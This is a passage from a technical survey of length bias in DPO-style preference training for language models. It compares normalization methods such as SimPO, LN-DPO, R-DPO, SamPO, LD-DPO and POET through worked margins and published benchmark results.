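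Across ten models and three TruthfulQA measures, 27 of the 30 scores rose. The exceptions were the three largest models, with 70 or 72 billion parameters, on the measure of how often the top-scoring option is correct. Qwen 2 72B's score on that measure fell from 0.44 to 0.40. Subtracting a constant from the logits generally lowered scores. The bias helped only because of how the test's options were written, and it added no knowledge to the models.

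DPO's log-ratios come from true probabilities, so they can't be positive for every possible token. They can still be mostly positive for the tokens in a particular answer, and a longer answer then gets a higher score in the same way.

### How much longer DPO makes answers

The length gaps in the data that Park and colleagues used are also small relative to the spread of lengths. The gap is 3.9 tokens in the dialogues, about a twentieth of the standard deviation of 74, and 2.7 tokens in the summaries, about a fifth of the standard deviation of 13.9. Length alone would therefore predict the labels poorly, particularly in the dialogues.

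The researchers trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on each dataset with DPO, setting $\beta$ to 0.5, 0.1 or 0.05, and sampled 256 answers from each trained model. The doubling of answer length described earlier comes from these runs, and a smaller $\beta$ made the answers longer. Much of the growth came early. In a dialogue run with $\beta$ at 0.1, answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at about that point, but length kept rising. Lu and colleagues later trained the same model with DPO on the same two datasets, and the answers averaged 250 tokens for dialogues and 54 for summaries.

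The effect of $\beta$ might seem to point to the scoring rule, but label bias predicts it too. Suppose raters' hidden scores include a small bonus $\lambda$ for each token, on top of quality $q$. The ideal policy from DPO's derivation then becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}\; e^{\lambda |y|/\beta},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Take a bonus of 0.001 per token. Between two equally good answers, raters would choose one that is 100 tokens longer only 52.5% of the time. In the ideal policy, however, those 100 tokens multiply the answer's probability by 1.2 when $\beta$ is 0.5, by 2.7 when it is 0.1, and by 7.4 when it is 0.05. A slight preference in the labels can therefore produce much longer answers even if training follows the theory exactly, and more so at a small $\beta$.

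Park and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing implicit reward with length. The two had little or no correlation on the preference data, but length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in reward on answers the trained models wrote. The researchers interpret this to mean that the reward has little or no length bias on familiar text but increases with length on unfamiliar text.

The KL inequality may explain at least part of the pattern more simply. On a policy's own answers, each further token adds to the expected implicit reward, whatever the policy has learned, so a model trained on random labels should show some correlation too, as long as training moved it away from the reference. The 30 to 46% range also includes models trained with an added length penalty, whose answers were only slightly longer than the starting model's. The correlation reflects a real length dependence in the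 score, but it doesn't show that the score caused the models to write more.

A model can also move away from the reference without writing more. In some of Park and colleagues' runs, models trained with a small $\beta$ and a length penalty moved further from the reference than models trained with plain DPO at a $\beta$ of 0.5, but their answers were just as short. Across all the runs, distance from the reference and answer length were only weakly related.

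Results for newer models vary. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained six models with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs. The models' answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts became 8 to 41% longer, with the average for Llama 3 8B Instruct rising from 326 to 393 tokens. Lu and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback, but their average only went from 421 to 422 tokens. They attribute this to the model's thorough earlier training, but that can't explain why the two teams got different results from the same model. Their training settings may have differed. The summed score alone therefore doesn't determine how much longer a model's answers become.

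### Training only on longer or shorter chosen answers

Lu and colleagues tested length dependence more directly by taking two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen answer was longer than the rejected one and one in which it was shorter. They trained Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on each set twice, once with DPO and once with SamPO, their token-sampling method. They evaluated the models on five benchmarks covering math, instruction following, physical common sense, general knowledge and truthfulness. Before preference training, Tulu 2 averaged 49.69 across the five.

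| Training pairs | Average with DPO | Average with SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer always longer | 50.99 | 50.75 |
| Chosen answer always shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 |
| All pairs | 51.97 | 52.81 |

With DPO, training on shorter chosen answers lowered the average score by nine points. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, the score fell from 37.17 to 6.00. That drop accounts for about three fifths of the difference between the two DPO subsets.

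Comparing the subsets doesn't isolate the effect of the arithmetic, because the labels also differ. Every label in the second set favors the shorter answer, so a model that learned brevity from it would be learning a preference that is actually in the data. The pairs may also differ in content. For example, a short answer may tend to win when the long one contains an error or ignores the instruction, and a model could learn different things from such pairs than from the rest.

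Lu and colleagues also tracked the implicit reward on a shared test set and found it much lower after training on the second subset. They attribute this to underestimation by DPO. But chosen answers in UltraFeedback are usually the longer ones, so a model that had correctly learned to prefer short answers would also have a low implicit reward on that test set.

The rows of the table are more informative, because DPO and SamPO used the same pairs and labels. On the second subset, SamPO scored nine points higher than DPO, so the choice of score matters there. On the first subset, the choice made almost no difference.

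But the benchmarks measure accuracy, and the researchers didn't report output lengths for this experiment. The models trained on shorter chosen answers may have become too brief or stopped writing sensible text. The second possibility fits the gradient formula. When rejected answers are longer, most terms lower the probability of text, and too many such terms could damage the model in general. SamPO drops the surplus terms. The experiment shows that unequal token counts can harm DPO training, but it doesn't establish that they make a model write longer answers.

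### Derivatives and likelihood

Liu and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that DPO is sensitive to length. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probability of each answer:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}.$$

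Each derivative is inversely proportional to the answer's probability, so it is far larger for a longer, less probable answer. They conclude that DPO mainly raises the chosen answer's probability when that answer is longer, and mainly lowers the rejected answer's probability when the rejected answer is longer. Lowering it doesn't necessarily make the short chosen answer more probable. Across a dataset, the model would then learn mainly from long chosen answers.

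The derivatives are correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If every token has a log-probability of −1, the derivative for a 300-token answer is $e^{100}$ (about $10^{43}$) times the derivative for a 200-token answer. If updates were that lopsided, the shorter answer in most pairs would have no effect.

Training changes the model's parameters, and these affect an answer's probability by some percentage. A 1% change in a tiny probability is a tiny absolute change, which exactly offsets the huge derivative. Taking derivatives with respect to log-probability accounts for this:

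$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} = +\beta\,\sigma(-m).$$

The two are equal and opposite for any pair of lengths. The remaining effect of length is that a longer answer has more terms in the gradient. This effect grows at most in proportion to the answer's length, not exponentially.

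Liu and colleagues also plot the difference in log-probability between chosen and rejected answers and find that it closely follows the difference in length, as it would for any summed log-probability. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, which at the start of training removes the whole difference in log-probability.

Their experiments are more convincing than the derivation. Their method, LD-DPO, gives less weight to the part of the longer answer beyond the shorter one's length. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same labels in separate runs, applying this discount to both answers, to chosen answers only, and to rejected answers only.

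| Where the discount applies | Average tokens, AlpacaEval 2 | Average tokens, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (plain DPO) | 393 | 323 |
| Chosen answers only | 352 | 302 |
| Rejected answers only | 351 | 283 |
| Both | 308 | 247 |

Since the labels stayed the same, the change in length came from the scoring. By the definition used here, at least part of plain DPO's extra length was a scoring artifact. However, the results don't fit the cause Liu and colleagues propose. They blame verbosity mainly on long chosen answers and expect the suppression of rejected answers to matter little. But discounting the rejected answers shortened the output as much as discounting the chosen ones on one benchmark, and more on the other. One reason may be that the end token of a long rejected answer lies in the discounted part, so the discount weakens the pressure on the model not to stop.

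### What the reference model offsets

Summing log-probabilities without a reference model would produce a much larger length effect. Suppose every token in a pair has a log-probability of −1, and the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 200. The totals are −300 and −200, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the margin starts at −10 and the pair gets almost the maximum weight. To close the gap by changing only the chosen answer's log-probability, training would have to raise its average per token from −1 to −0.67. If the shorter answer is the chosen one, the margin starts at +10 and the pair's weight is about 0.00005, so the model learns almost nothing from it. With a reference model, both pairs start with a margin of zero and a weight of one half.

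Meng and colleagues measured how much of this effect remains after training. They compared DPO with two versions of SimPO, their own method, which uses no reference model. The standard version averages log-probabilities, and the other sums them. For each trained model, they calculated the average log-probability of each held-out answer and correlated it with the answer's length. A correlation of 1 would mean that longer answers always had a higher average.

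| Score used in training | Correlation of average log-probability with length |
|---|---|
| Summed log-probability, no reference | 0.82 |
| Summed log-ratio to the reference (DPO) | 0.59 |
| Averaged log-probability, no reference (SimPO) | 0.34 |

As in the example, the model trained with the summed version tended to give the rejected answer the higher average log-probability when the chosen answer was shorter. DPO's reference model offsets only part of this effect. The baseline for the correlation should be the starting model's value, which was already close to SimPO's, rather than zero.

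A stronger correlation with length didn't mean longer output. Meng and colleagues trained four models with both methods, and their average answer lengths on AlpacaEval 2 changed as follows.

| Starting model | Change in length with DPO | Change in length with SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | +62% | +104% |
| Mistral Instruct | +8% | +31% |
| Llama 3 Base | +46% | +66% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | −2% | −5% |

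DPO's answers were shorter than SimPO's in three of the four cases. SimPO doubled the length of one model's answers even though its score doesn't grow with the number of tokens, so summing can't be the only cause of long output. The methods differ in other ways, including the reference model and SimPO's minimum target margin, so the comparison doesn't show how much summing contributes to the increase in length under DPO.

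Meng and colleagues ran a cleaner test by changing only DPO's sum to an average. Benchmark results improved for Mistral Base, whose training data had chosen answers much longer than the rejected ones, but not for Mistral Instruct, whose chosen and rejected answers were similar in length. This fits the split of the margin, in which the shared drift matters only when lengths differ. It also means that the effect of summing is hardest to separate from the effect of the labels in the datasets where summing matters most.

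## Choosing a length normalization

Researchers have proposed several ways to make a summed score depend less on the token count. Some methods divide the score by the count, some subtract a penalty for each token, and others down-weight or drop part of the longer answer. These methods rest on different assumptions about length, and they can give different results for which answer in a pair the model currently ranks higher.

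The following pair shows how they differ. $S$ is an answer's summed log-probability under the policy, $R$ is its summed log-ratio to the reference model, and $n$ is its number of tokens.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens ($n$) | 100 | 200 |
| Log-probability ($S$) | −120 | −200 |
| Log-ratio ($R$) | +6 | +8 |
| Log-ratio of the first 100 tokens | +6 | +5 |

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the DPO margin is 0.1 × (6 − 8) = −0.2, so the pair counts as wrongly ranked under DPO. But the chosen answer has gained more per token, 0.06 against 0.04 for the rejected answer.

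### Averaging log-probabilities

The simplest methods drop the reference model and compare average log-probabilities. RRHF, a ranking method from 2023, uses the loss

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{S_l}{n_l} - \frac{S_w}{n_w}\right) - c\,S_w.$$

The first term is zero once the chosen answer has the higher average. The second term, weighted by $c$, trains the model to imitate the chosen answer. In the example, the chosen answer averages −1.2 and the rejected answer −1.0, so the first term is 0.2 and the pair counts as wrongly ranked.

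ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization, 2024) turns each average back into a probability, $p = e^{S/n}$, and compares the odds:

$$-\log p_w - c\,\log \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right).$$

Here $p$ is 0.30 for the chosen answer and 0.37 for the rejected one, and the difference in log-odds is −0.30. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) showed in *RainbowPO* that this difference is close to the plain difference between the averages, multiplied by $1/(1-p_l)$, which is −0.32 in this example. ORPO is therefore also length-normalized, although its use of odds makes this hard to see.

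SimPO compares the averages directly and subtracts a target margin $\gamma$:

$$m_{\text{SimPO}} = \beta\left(\frac{S_w}{n_w} - \frac{S_l}{n_l}\right) - \gamma.$$

At $\beta = 2$ the example scores −0.4 before the target margin, and −1.4 if $\gamma$ is 1.

All three methods assume that an answer's average log-probability is a fair measure of it at any length, which is only roughly true. Later tokens are often easier to predict because they have more context, so a long answer can have a high average for reasons unrelated to quality.

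Meng and colleagues tested how much averaging matters by removing it from SimPO. They also tried setting the target margin to zero. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training method | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with $\gamma = 0$ | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO with sums instead of averages | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |

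Without averaging, SimPO did worse than DPO, and its outputs contained long, repetitive passages. Mistral Base's answers grew from 1,868 to 2,345 characters, while Mistral Instruct's became slightly shorter on the same benchmark, so the loss of quality there wasn't simply due to extra length. A related method, CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization), also sums log-probabilities without a reference model, and adds an imitation term. After a search over three values of $\beta$, it reached only 9.8% and 23.8%, which suggests the poor results for sums weren't due to one bad setting.

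Averaging isn't enough for good results, though. RRHF and ORPO both average, and both had lower length-controlled win rates than DPO in all four settings that Meng and colleagues tested.

Dropping the reference model saves computation. In one test, SimPO used 10% less memory and about 20% less time than a standard implementation of DPO, although DPO can match the memory use by running the reference model separately. But without the reference model, nothing in the loss keeps the policy near its starting point. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with SimPO at three learning rates, the highest rate gave the best chat results but hurt math (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU).

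| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| 0.0000004 | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 0.0000005 | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 0.000001 | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

The learning rate made little difference for Gemma 2 9B, so the trade-off depends on the model. Adding an imitation term to SimPO recovered some of the Llama model's math ability but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7% to 41.4%.

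### Averaging log-ratios

Length-normalized DPO, or LN-DPO, keeps the reference model and divides each log-ratio by the token count:

$$m_{\text{LN}} = \beta\left(\frac{R_w}{n_w} - \frac{R_l}{n_l}\right).$$

LN-DPO gives the example a score of 0.02$\beta$, or +0.10 at $\beta = 5$, so it ranks the pair correctly. SimPO ranks it wrongly, even though both methods average log-probabilities over tokens. The difference comes from the reference model, which already favored the rejected answer, with an average log-probability of −1.04 against −1.26 for the chosen one. Training has narrowed that gap from 0.22 to 0.20. LN-DPO's score is based on this change, whereas SimPO's is based only on the gap that remains.

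In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe LN-DPO as a version of SimPO whose target margin varies from pair to pair. The target is the reference model's gap between the averages, here −0.22, so LN-DPO sets a high target only where the reference model already favors the chosen answer. They argue that this makes LN-DPO less sensitive to wrong labels, but it also depends on having a good reference model.

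A mixture of SimPO and LN-DPO may work better than either alone. Zhao and colleagues multiplied the reference model's gap by a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 gives SimPO and 1 gives LN-DPO. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, an intermediate weight raised the length-controlled win rate from LN-DPO's 44.3% to 47.5%.

Dividing by length has a theoretical cost, because LN-DPO no longer follows from the RLHF objective. Suppose training ran to completion and the averaged scores matched the raters' scores $r$, up to a constant $c$ for each prompt. The policy would then be

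$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,n\,(r(x,y) + c)/\beta}.$$

The token count still appears, now in the exponent. If two equally good answers each have $r + c = 0.1$ and $\beta$ is 5, training multiplies the probability of a 100-token answer by 7.4 and that of a 200-token answer by 55. If $r + c$ were −0.1, training would divide the probabilities by the same factors. The margins would not depend on length, but the policy would exaggerate quality differences between long answers.

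Training results are mixed. In the test by Meng and colleagues described earlier, averaging DPO's log-ratios raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% for Mistral Base, whose pairs differed more in length, but lowered it from 26.8% to 21.7% for Mistral Instruct. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs of its own answers, a setup closer to Mistral Instruct's, and averaging still helped. The length-controlled win rate rose from 41.9% to 44.3%, and the average answer shrank from 2,169 to 1,942 characters. The raw win rate barely changed, from 42.3% to 42.4%, so the judge liked the shorter answers about as much.

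### Correcting for raters who like length

The methods so far treat length as a flaw in the score. It can also be a flaw in the labels, particularly when another model supplies them. Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, derives averaging from this assumption. Suppose the labelling model's reward grows in proportion to length:

$$r_{\text{LM}}(x,y) = |y|\; r^*(x,y),$$

where $r^*$ is the quality that developers want and $|y|$ is the token count. If the policy's log-probability takes the place of the labeller's reward, the desired quality becomes an average:

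$$r^*(x,y) = \frac{\log \pi(y \mid x)}{|y|}.$$

Putting $r^*$ into the logistic function, as in the Bradley–Terry model, gives SimPO's loss without its target margin and with $\beta$ set to 1.

Malladi acknowledges that she built this argument by working backwards from the idea of averaging, has no reason to think that $r^*$ obeys the Bradley–Terry model, and can't connect the labelling model's reward to what people want.

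A further problem is that averaging changes only how the model fits the labels, which still come from $r_{\text{LM}}$. Suppose one answer has 100 tokens and a quality of 0.03, and another has 200 tokens and a quality of 0.02. The labeller's rewards are 3 and 4, so it will usually choose the longer, worse answer. SimPO's loss then trains the model to give that answer the higher average log-probability.

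R-DPO, the length-regularized method of Park and colleagues, accounts for the raters' preference more directly. It subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward that the policy maximizes, which changes the ideal policy to

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{(r(x,y) - \alpha |y|)/\beta}.$$

Solving for the raters' reward $r$ and putting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives

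$$m_{\text{R}} = \beta\,(R_w - R_l) + \alpha\,(n_w - n_l).$$

The penalty has a plus sign because this expression predicts the raters' choice. The second term represents the part of that choice due to length, so the policy has to account only for the rest. If raters give a bonus of $\lambda$ per token, as in the earlier example of label bias, setting $\alpha = \lambda$ cancels it exactly. R-DPO thus corrects a bias in the labels and does not change the sum. It assumes that raters value every extra token equally.

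The length term doesn't change as the model learns, so in practice it reweights the pairs. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the example's margin falls from −0.2 to −0.2 − 1 = −1.2, and the pair's weight in the gradient, $\sigma(-m)$, rises from 0.55 to 0.77. If the raters had chosen the 200-token answer instead, the weight would have fallen from 0.45 to 0.23.

A larger $\alpha$ can make the length term outweigh the rest of the margin. At 0.05, a 100-token gap contributes 5 to the margin. On the first training step, such a pair would have a weight of 0.993 if the shorter answer was preferred and 0.007 if the longer one was, so training would nearly ignore the pairs where the longer answer was preferred. A suitable $\alpha$ therefore depends on how much answer lengths differ in the dataset.

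Park and colleagues tested R-DPO on the dialogue and summary datasets described earlier. At the same $\beta$, R-DPO produced much shorter answers than plain DPO. Its win rate was slightly higher for dialogues and slightly lower for summaries, but neither difference was statistically significant. R-DPO gained more when it used a small $\beta$ and matched the answer length of plain DPO with a large $\beta$. Its win rate was then higher by nearly 20% for dialogues and 15% for summaries. This comparison changes both $\beta$ and the penalty. It shows that the penalty lets developers use a smaller $\beta$ without the usual growth in length.

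### Using equal numbers of tokens

A different approach keeps DPO's sum but gives both answers the same number of terms. SamPO does this by random sampling. If $k$ is the shorter answer's token count and $\ell_t$ is the log-ratio of token $t$, then

$$m_{\text{Sam}} = \beta\left(\sum_{t \in A_w} \ell_{w,t} - \sum_{t \in A_l} \ell_{l,t}\right), \qquad |A_w| = |A_l| = k,$$

where $A_w$ and $A_l$ are random sets of positions in the two answers. In the example, SamPO uses all 100 tokens of the chosen answer and a random half of the rejected answer's tokens, whose log-ratios sum to 4 on average. The expected margin is 0.1 × (6 − 4) = +0.2.

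Individual draws can differ considerably from this. If the rejected answer's token log-ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin has a standard deviation of about 0.35, and more than a quarter of draws would give the wrong ranking. The noise averages out over many pairs, but it makes each update less reliable.

Lu and colleagues also tried a version of SamPO without randomness. It averages the log-ratios as LN-DPO does, then multiplies by the mean of the two token counts. This keeps the token-for-token comparison in the DPO margin and removes the part due to the length gap. It gives the example a margin of 0.1 × 150 × 0.02 = +0.3. On Tulu 2, this version had a length-controlled win rate of 14.5%, compared with 17.6% for SamPO and 15.0% for DPO. Lu and colleagues explain the lower win rate by saying that averaging removes useful variation among tokens. But the expected margins of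 this version and SamPO differ only in scale, so SamPO's higher win rate may be due to the randomness or the difference in scale.

They also had people judge a 72-billion-parameter model after training it on about 480,000 preference pairs. Annotators marked each answer as acceptable or incorrect.

| Task | Before preference training | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 81.3% | 85.3% | 87.5% |
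| Logical reasoning | 69.5% | 73.3% | 83.6% |
| Role-play | 59.1% | 57.4% | 63.6% |

This evidence is unusual because the field relies mostly on AI judges, and it covers a much larger model than most of these comparisons. However, SamPO doesn't always shorten answers. In Lu and colleagues' runs with the small Pythia model, it cut dialogue answers from DPO's 250 tokens to 113 but lengthened summaries from 54 to 70.

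LD-DPO treats the tokens differently according to their position. It counts the first $k$ tokens of each answer in full and multiplies the rest by a weight $\rho$ between 0 and 1:

$$R^{\text{LD}} = \sum_{t \le k} \ell_t + \rho \sum_{t > k} \ell_t.$$

The rejected answer in the example scores 5 + 3$\rho$, so the margin is 0.1 − 0.3$\rho$. It is −0.05 at $\rho = 0.5$ and is positive when $\rho$ is below one third.

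POET (Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training) cuts the longer answer to the length of the shorter one, which gives early tokens more influence. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025), which introduced the method, argues that these tokens matter most when a model writes because all later tokens depend on them. POET works with either DPO or SimPO, and the paper reports higher AlpacaEval 2 scores for both. With DPO, the example's margin is 0.1 × (6 − 5) = +0.1.

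POET with DPO gives the same score as LD-DPO with $\rho = 0$, since a language model's probabilities for early tokens don't depend on later ones. Liu and colleagues tried a range of values for $\rho$ on Llama 3 8B Instruct and got the best results at 0.5, so for this model at least, the end of the longer answer contained useful information. Most of the reduction in answer length came from lowering $\rho$ from 1 to 0.5.

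Cutting or discounting the end of an answer is riskiest when the answer's quality depends on its last part, as in a math solution with an error in the final step. It also removes or weakens the longer answer's end token, which affects stopping as described earlier. SamPO samples all positions equally, so it avoids the first problem but only reduces the second.

### The example under each method

The margins are on different scales, so only their signs are comparable.

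| Method | Settings | Margin | Ranks the chosen answer higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta$ = 0.1 | −0.2 | No |
| ORPO | None | −0.30 | No |
| SimPO, before target margin | $\beta$ = 2 | −0.4 | No |
| LN-DPO | $\beta$ = 5 | +0.10 | Yes |
| R-DPO | $\beta$ = 0.1, $\alpha$ = 0.01 | −1.2 | No |
| SamPO, expected | $\beta$ = 0.1 | +0.2 | Yes |
| LD-DPO | $\beta$ = 0.1, $\rho$ = 0.5 | −0.05 | No |
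| POET with DPO | $\beta$ = 0.1 | +0.1 | Yes |

A negative margin means that training will change the model more strongly on this pair, not that the method has failed. R-DPO gives the most negative margin of the DPO variants because it is designed to learn more from pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred.

### LD-DPO's comparison over six settings

Liu and colleagues compared LD-DPO with other methods on base and chat versions of three models, using UltraFeedback in every run. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

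| Starting model | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Base | 6.7% | 7.6% | 7.3% | 8.8% | 10.4% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 25.5% | 26.3% | 26.4% | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 12.6% | 12.2% | 10.0% | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.2% | 41.1% | 39.1% | 40.8% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2 7B Base | 10.2% | 8.8% | 12.1% | 10.9% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 35.6% | 38.9% | 35.1% | 37.1% | 40.9% |

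LD-DPO had the highest win rate in all six settings, though it beat SimPO by only 0.06 points on Qwen2 Base. SamPO improved on DPO in all six, R-DPO in four and SimPO in three. LD-DPO's answers were 8 to 39% shorter than DPO's. They were shorter than the starting model's in every case, even though the chosen answers in UltraFeedback are usually the longer ones. If the score had added no length preference beyond the one in the labels, training would probably have lengthened the answers, so LD-DPO may overcorrect.

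Liu and colleagues didn't tune the methods equally. They tried ten values of $\rho$ for LD-DPO and used benchmark results to choose a different one for each model, but they list only one configuration each for SimPO and R-DPO. Selecting the best of several runs inflates a score even when the values tried are equally good. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, length-controlled win rates had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. With independent noise of that size, the best of ten equivalent runs would score about 1.2 points above their average. This could explain LD-DPO's smallest leads, but not its gains of 2.7 to 5.3 points over DPO in five of the six settings.

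### Why rankings disagree

Five research teams have compared some of these methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The table shows each team's length-controlled win rate for DPO and how many percentage points above or below it the other methods scored. *IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of the five comparisons.

| Team | Source of the answers | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
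|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 itself | 40.3% | +0.8 | +4.4 | – | – |
| Lu and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 23.2% | +4.2 | +8.1 | +8.8 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 40.2% | +0.9 | −1.1 | +0.6 | +3.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3 itself | 38.0% | – | +10.0 | – | – |
| Jang and colleagues | Llama 3 itself | 39.0% | −0.2 | +4.5 | – | – |

SimPO's scores range from ten points above DPO's to one point below. In the first four comparisons, each team's own method scored highest among the models that team trained, but in Jang and colleagues' comparison, SimPO beat their method on this measure. Zhao and colleagues' method, RainbowPO, combines averaging with a mixed reference and a weight for each pair.

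Some of the variation comes from the data and the judge model, but tuning can easily account for differences of this size. In the learning-rate experiment above, doubling the rate from 0.0000005 to 0.000001 raised SimPO's score by nine points. Liu and colleagues used the lower rate for every method and set $\gamma$ to 1.0 for all six models, while Meng and colleagues' choices of $\gamma$ ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 across their four main settings. Lu and colleagues kept almost all settings the same across models. Their SimPO run did very well on Llama 3, but on Tulu 2 it had a length-controlled win rate of 7.8%, below both DPO's 15.0% and the untrained model's 10.0%, and its math score fell by eleven points.

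Using the same settings for every method favors some methods over others, because averaged scores need a larger $\beta$. Ahrabian and colleagues therefore searched over settings for each method. They trained Phi-3 Medium on pairs about safety and helpfulness, tested it on prompts from a different dataset, and scored the responses with a reward model. They tried five values of $\beta$ for DPO, six for LN-DPO, and 24 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO, as well as several learning rates and training lengths. The study used about 86,000 GPU hours.

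DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO scored almost the same at their best settings. Compared with DPO, average reward was 0.3% higher for LN-DPO and 2.7% higher for SimPO. In direct comparisons between the best models, SimPO's answers beat DPO's 51% of the time. Answer length differed more. LN-DPO's answers were 16% shorter than DPO's, and SimPO's were 23% shorter than DPO's.

Ahrabian and colleagues found clearer differences between the methods when they looked beyond the best runs. DPO's quality dropped sharply between its best model and its 75th-percentile model, and both averaged methods did better than DPO on average across settings. Averaging was therefore the safer choice for a team that can do only a few runs. These results come from one model and one pair of datasets.

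Jang and colleagues tuned their method, IRPO, with both summed and averaged scores, so averaging is the main difference between the two versions. IRPO uses log-probabilities without a reference model and replaces SimPO's fixed target margin with one estimated by a classifier trained to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones.

| Starting model and labels | Length-controlled, sum | Length-controlled, average | Raw, sum | Raw, average |
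|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct, older labelling model | 40.0% | 41.3% | 45.3% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, newer labelling model | 48.3% | 52.3% | 51.2% | 44.0% |
| Mistral Base | 12.9% | 17.8% | 13.7% | 15.6% |
| Mistral Instruct | 28.1% | 28.0% | 38.1% | 29.4% |

Averaging raised the length-controlled win rate in three of the four settings and lowered the raw win rate in three. A team would therefore tend to recommend averaging if it reported the length-controlled rate, but advise against it if it reported the raw rate. Meng and colleagues found a smaller disagreement between the two measures with better labels for Llama 3. DPO and SimPO tied at 47.5% on raw win rate, but SimPO led by 53.7% to 48.2% on length-controlled win rate.

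The names in these tables can also be misleading. Lu and colleagues list R-DPO as "Length-normed DPO", although it adds a penalty instead of dividing by length.

### What open training recipes use

Several openly documented training recipes average the log-ratios. *Tülu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, uses LN-DPO with $\beta$ at 5, and the institute kept LN-DPO for *OLMo 3* (2025). *Limite 1B*, mentioned earlier, also averages the log-ratios. Hugging Face, however, trained SmolLM3 (2025) with Anchored Preference Optimization, which keeps DPO's summed log-ratios.

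These choices are weak evidence that LN-DPO is best, since recipes often borrow settings from one another. But they show that it works in full training pipelines, where developers care about math, coding and instruction following as well as chat. It is also easy to adopt, because it needs only one change to DPO's score and a new value of $\beta$.

The main options compare as follows. Averaging can also make answers too short in some conditions, which the next section covers.

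| Method | What is normalized | When it suits | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF, ORPO | Average log-probability, with an imitation term | Training without a reference model, when keeping math ability matters (ORPO) | Lower chat scores than DPO in Meng and colleagues' tests |
| SimPO | Average log-probability, with a target margin | Chat training with a budget for tuning | Sensitive to $\gamma$ and learning rate; can damage math and general knowledge |
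| LN-DPO | Average log-ratio | A good reference model and few tuning runs | Needs a much larger $\beta$; hurt one model whose pairs had similar lengths |
| R-DPO | Length preference in the labels | Raters with a known, steady liking for length | A large $\alpha$ makes training ignore pairs in which the longer answer won |
| SamPO | Number of tokens, by random sampling | Pairs with very unequal lengths, where quality may depend on any part | Noisy margins; lengthened summaries in one test |
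| LD-DPO | Weight of the longer answer's extra tokens | Reducing verbosity when there is time to tune $\rho$ | Best $\rho$ varies by model; answers can end up shorter than before training |
| POET | Number of tokens, by cutting the longer answer | Pairs whose difference shows early | Ignores errors and conclusions after the cut; removes one end token |

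## When averaging rewards short or early-ending answers

An averaged score can still depend on length, because later tokens are usually easier to predict. Suppose a 100-token answer has an average log-probability of −1.4 over its first half and −1.0 over its second, so the whole answer averages −1.2. Ending it halfway would lower the average to −1.4. A rejected answer's score could be lowered this way without the model learning anything about what made the answer bad.

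### The REFA conjecture

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *REFA*, argue that training takes this shortcut. They conjecture that for some coherent answers, the average uncertainty per token falls as the answer gets longer:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial n}\left(-\frac{S}{n}\right) < 0,$$

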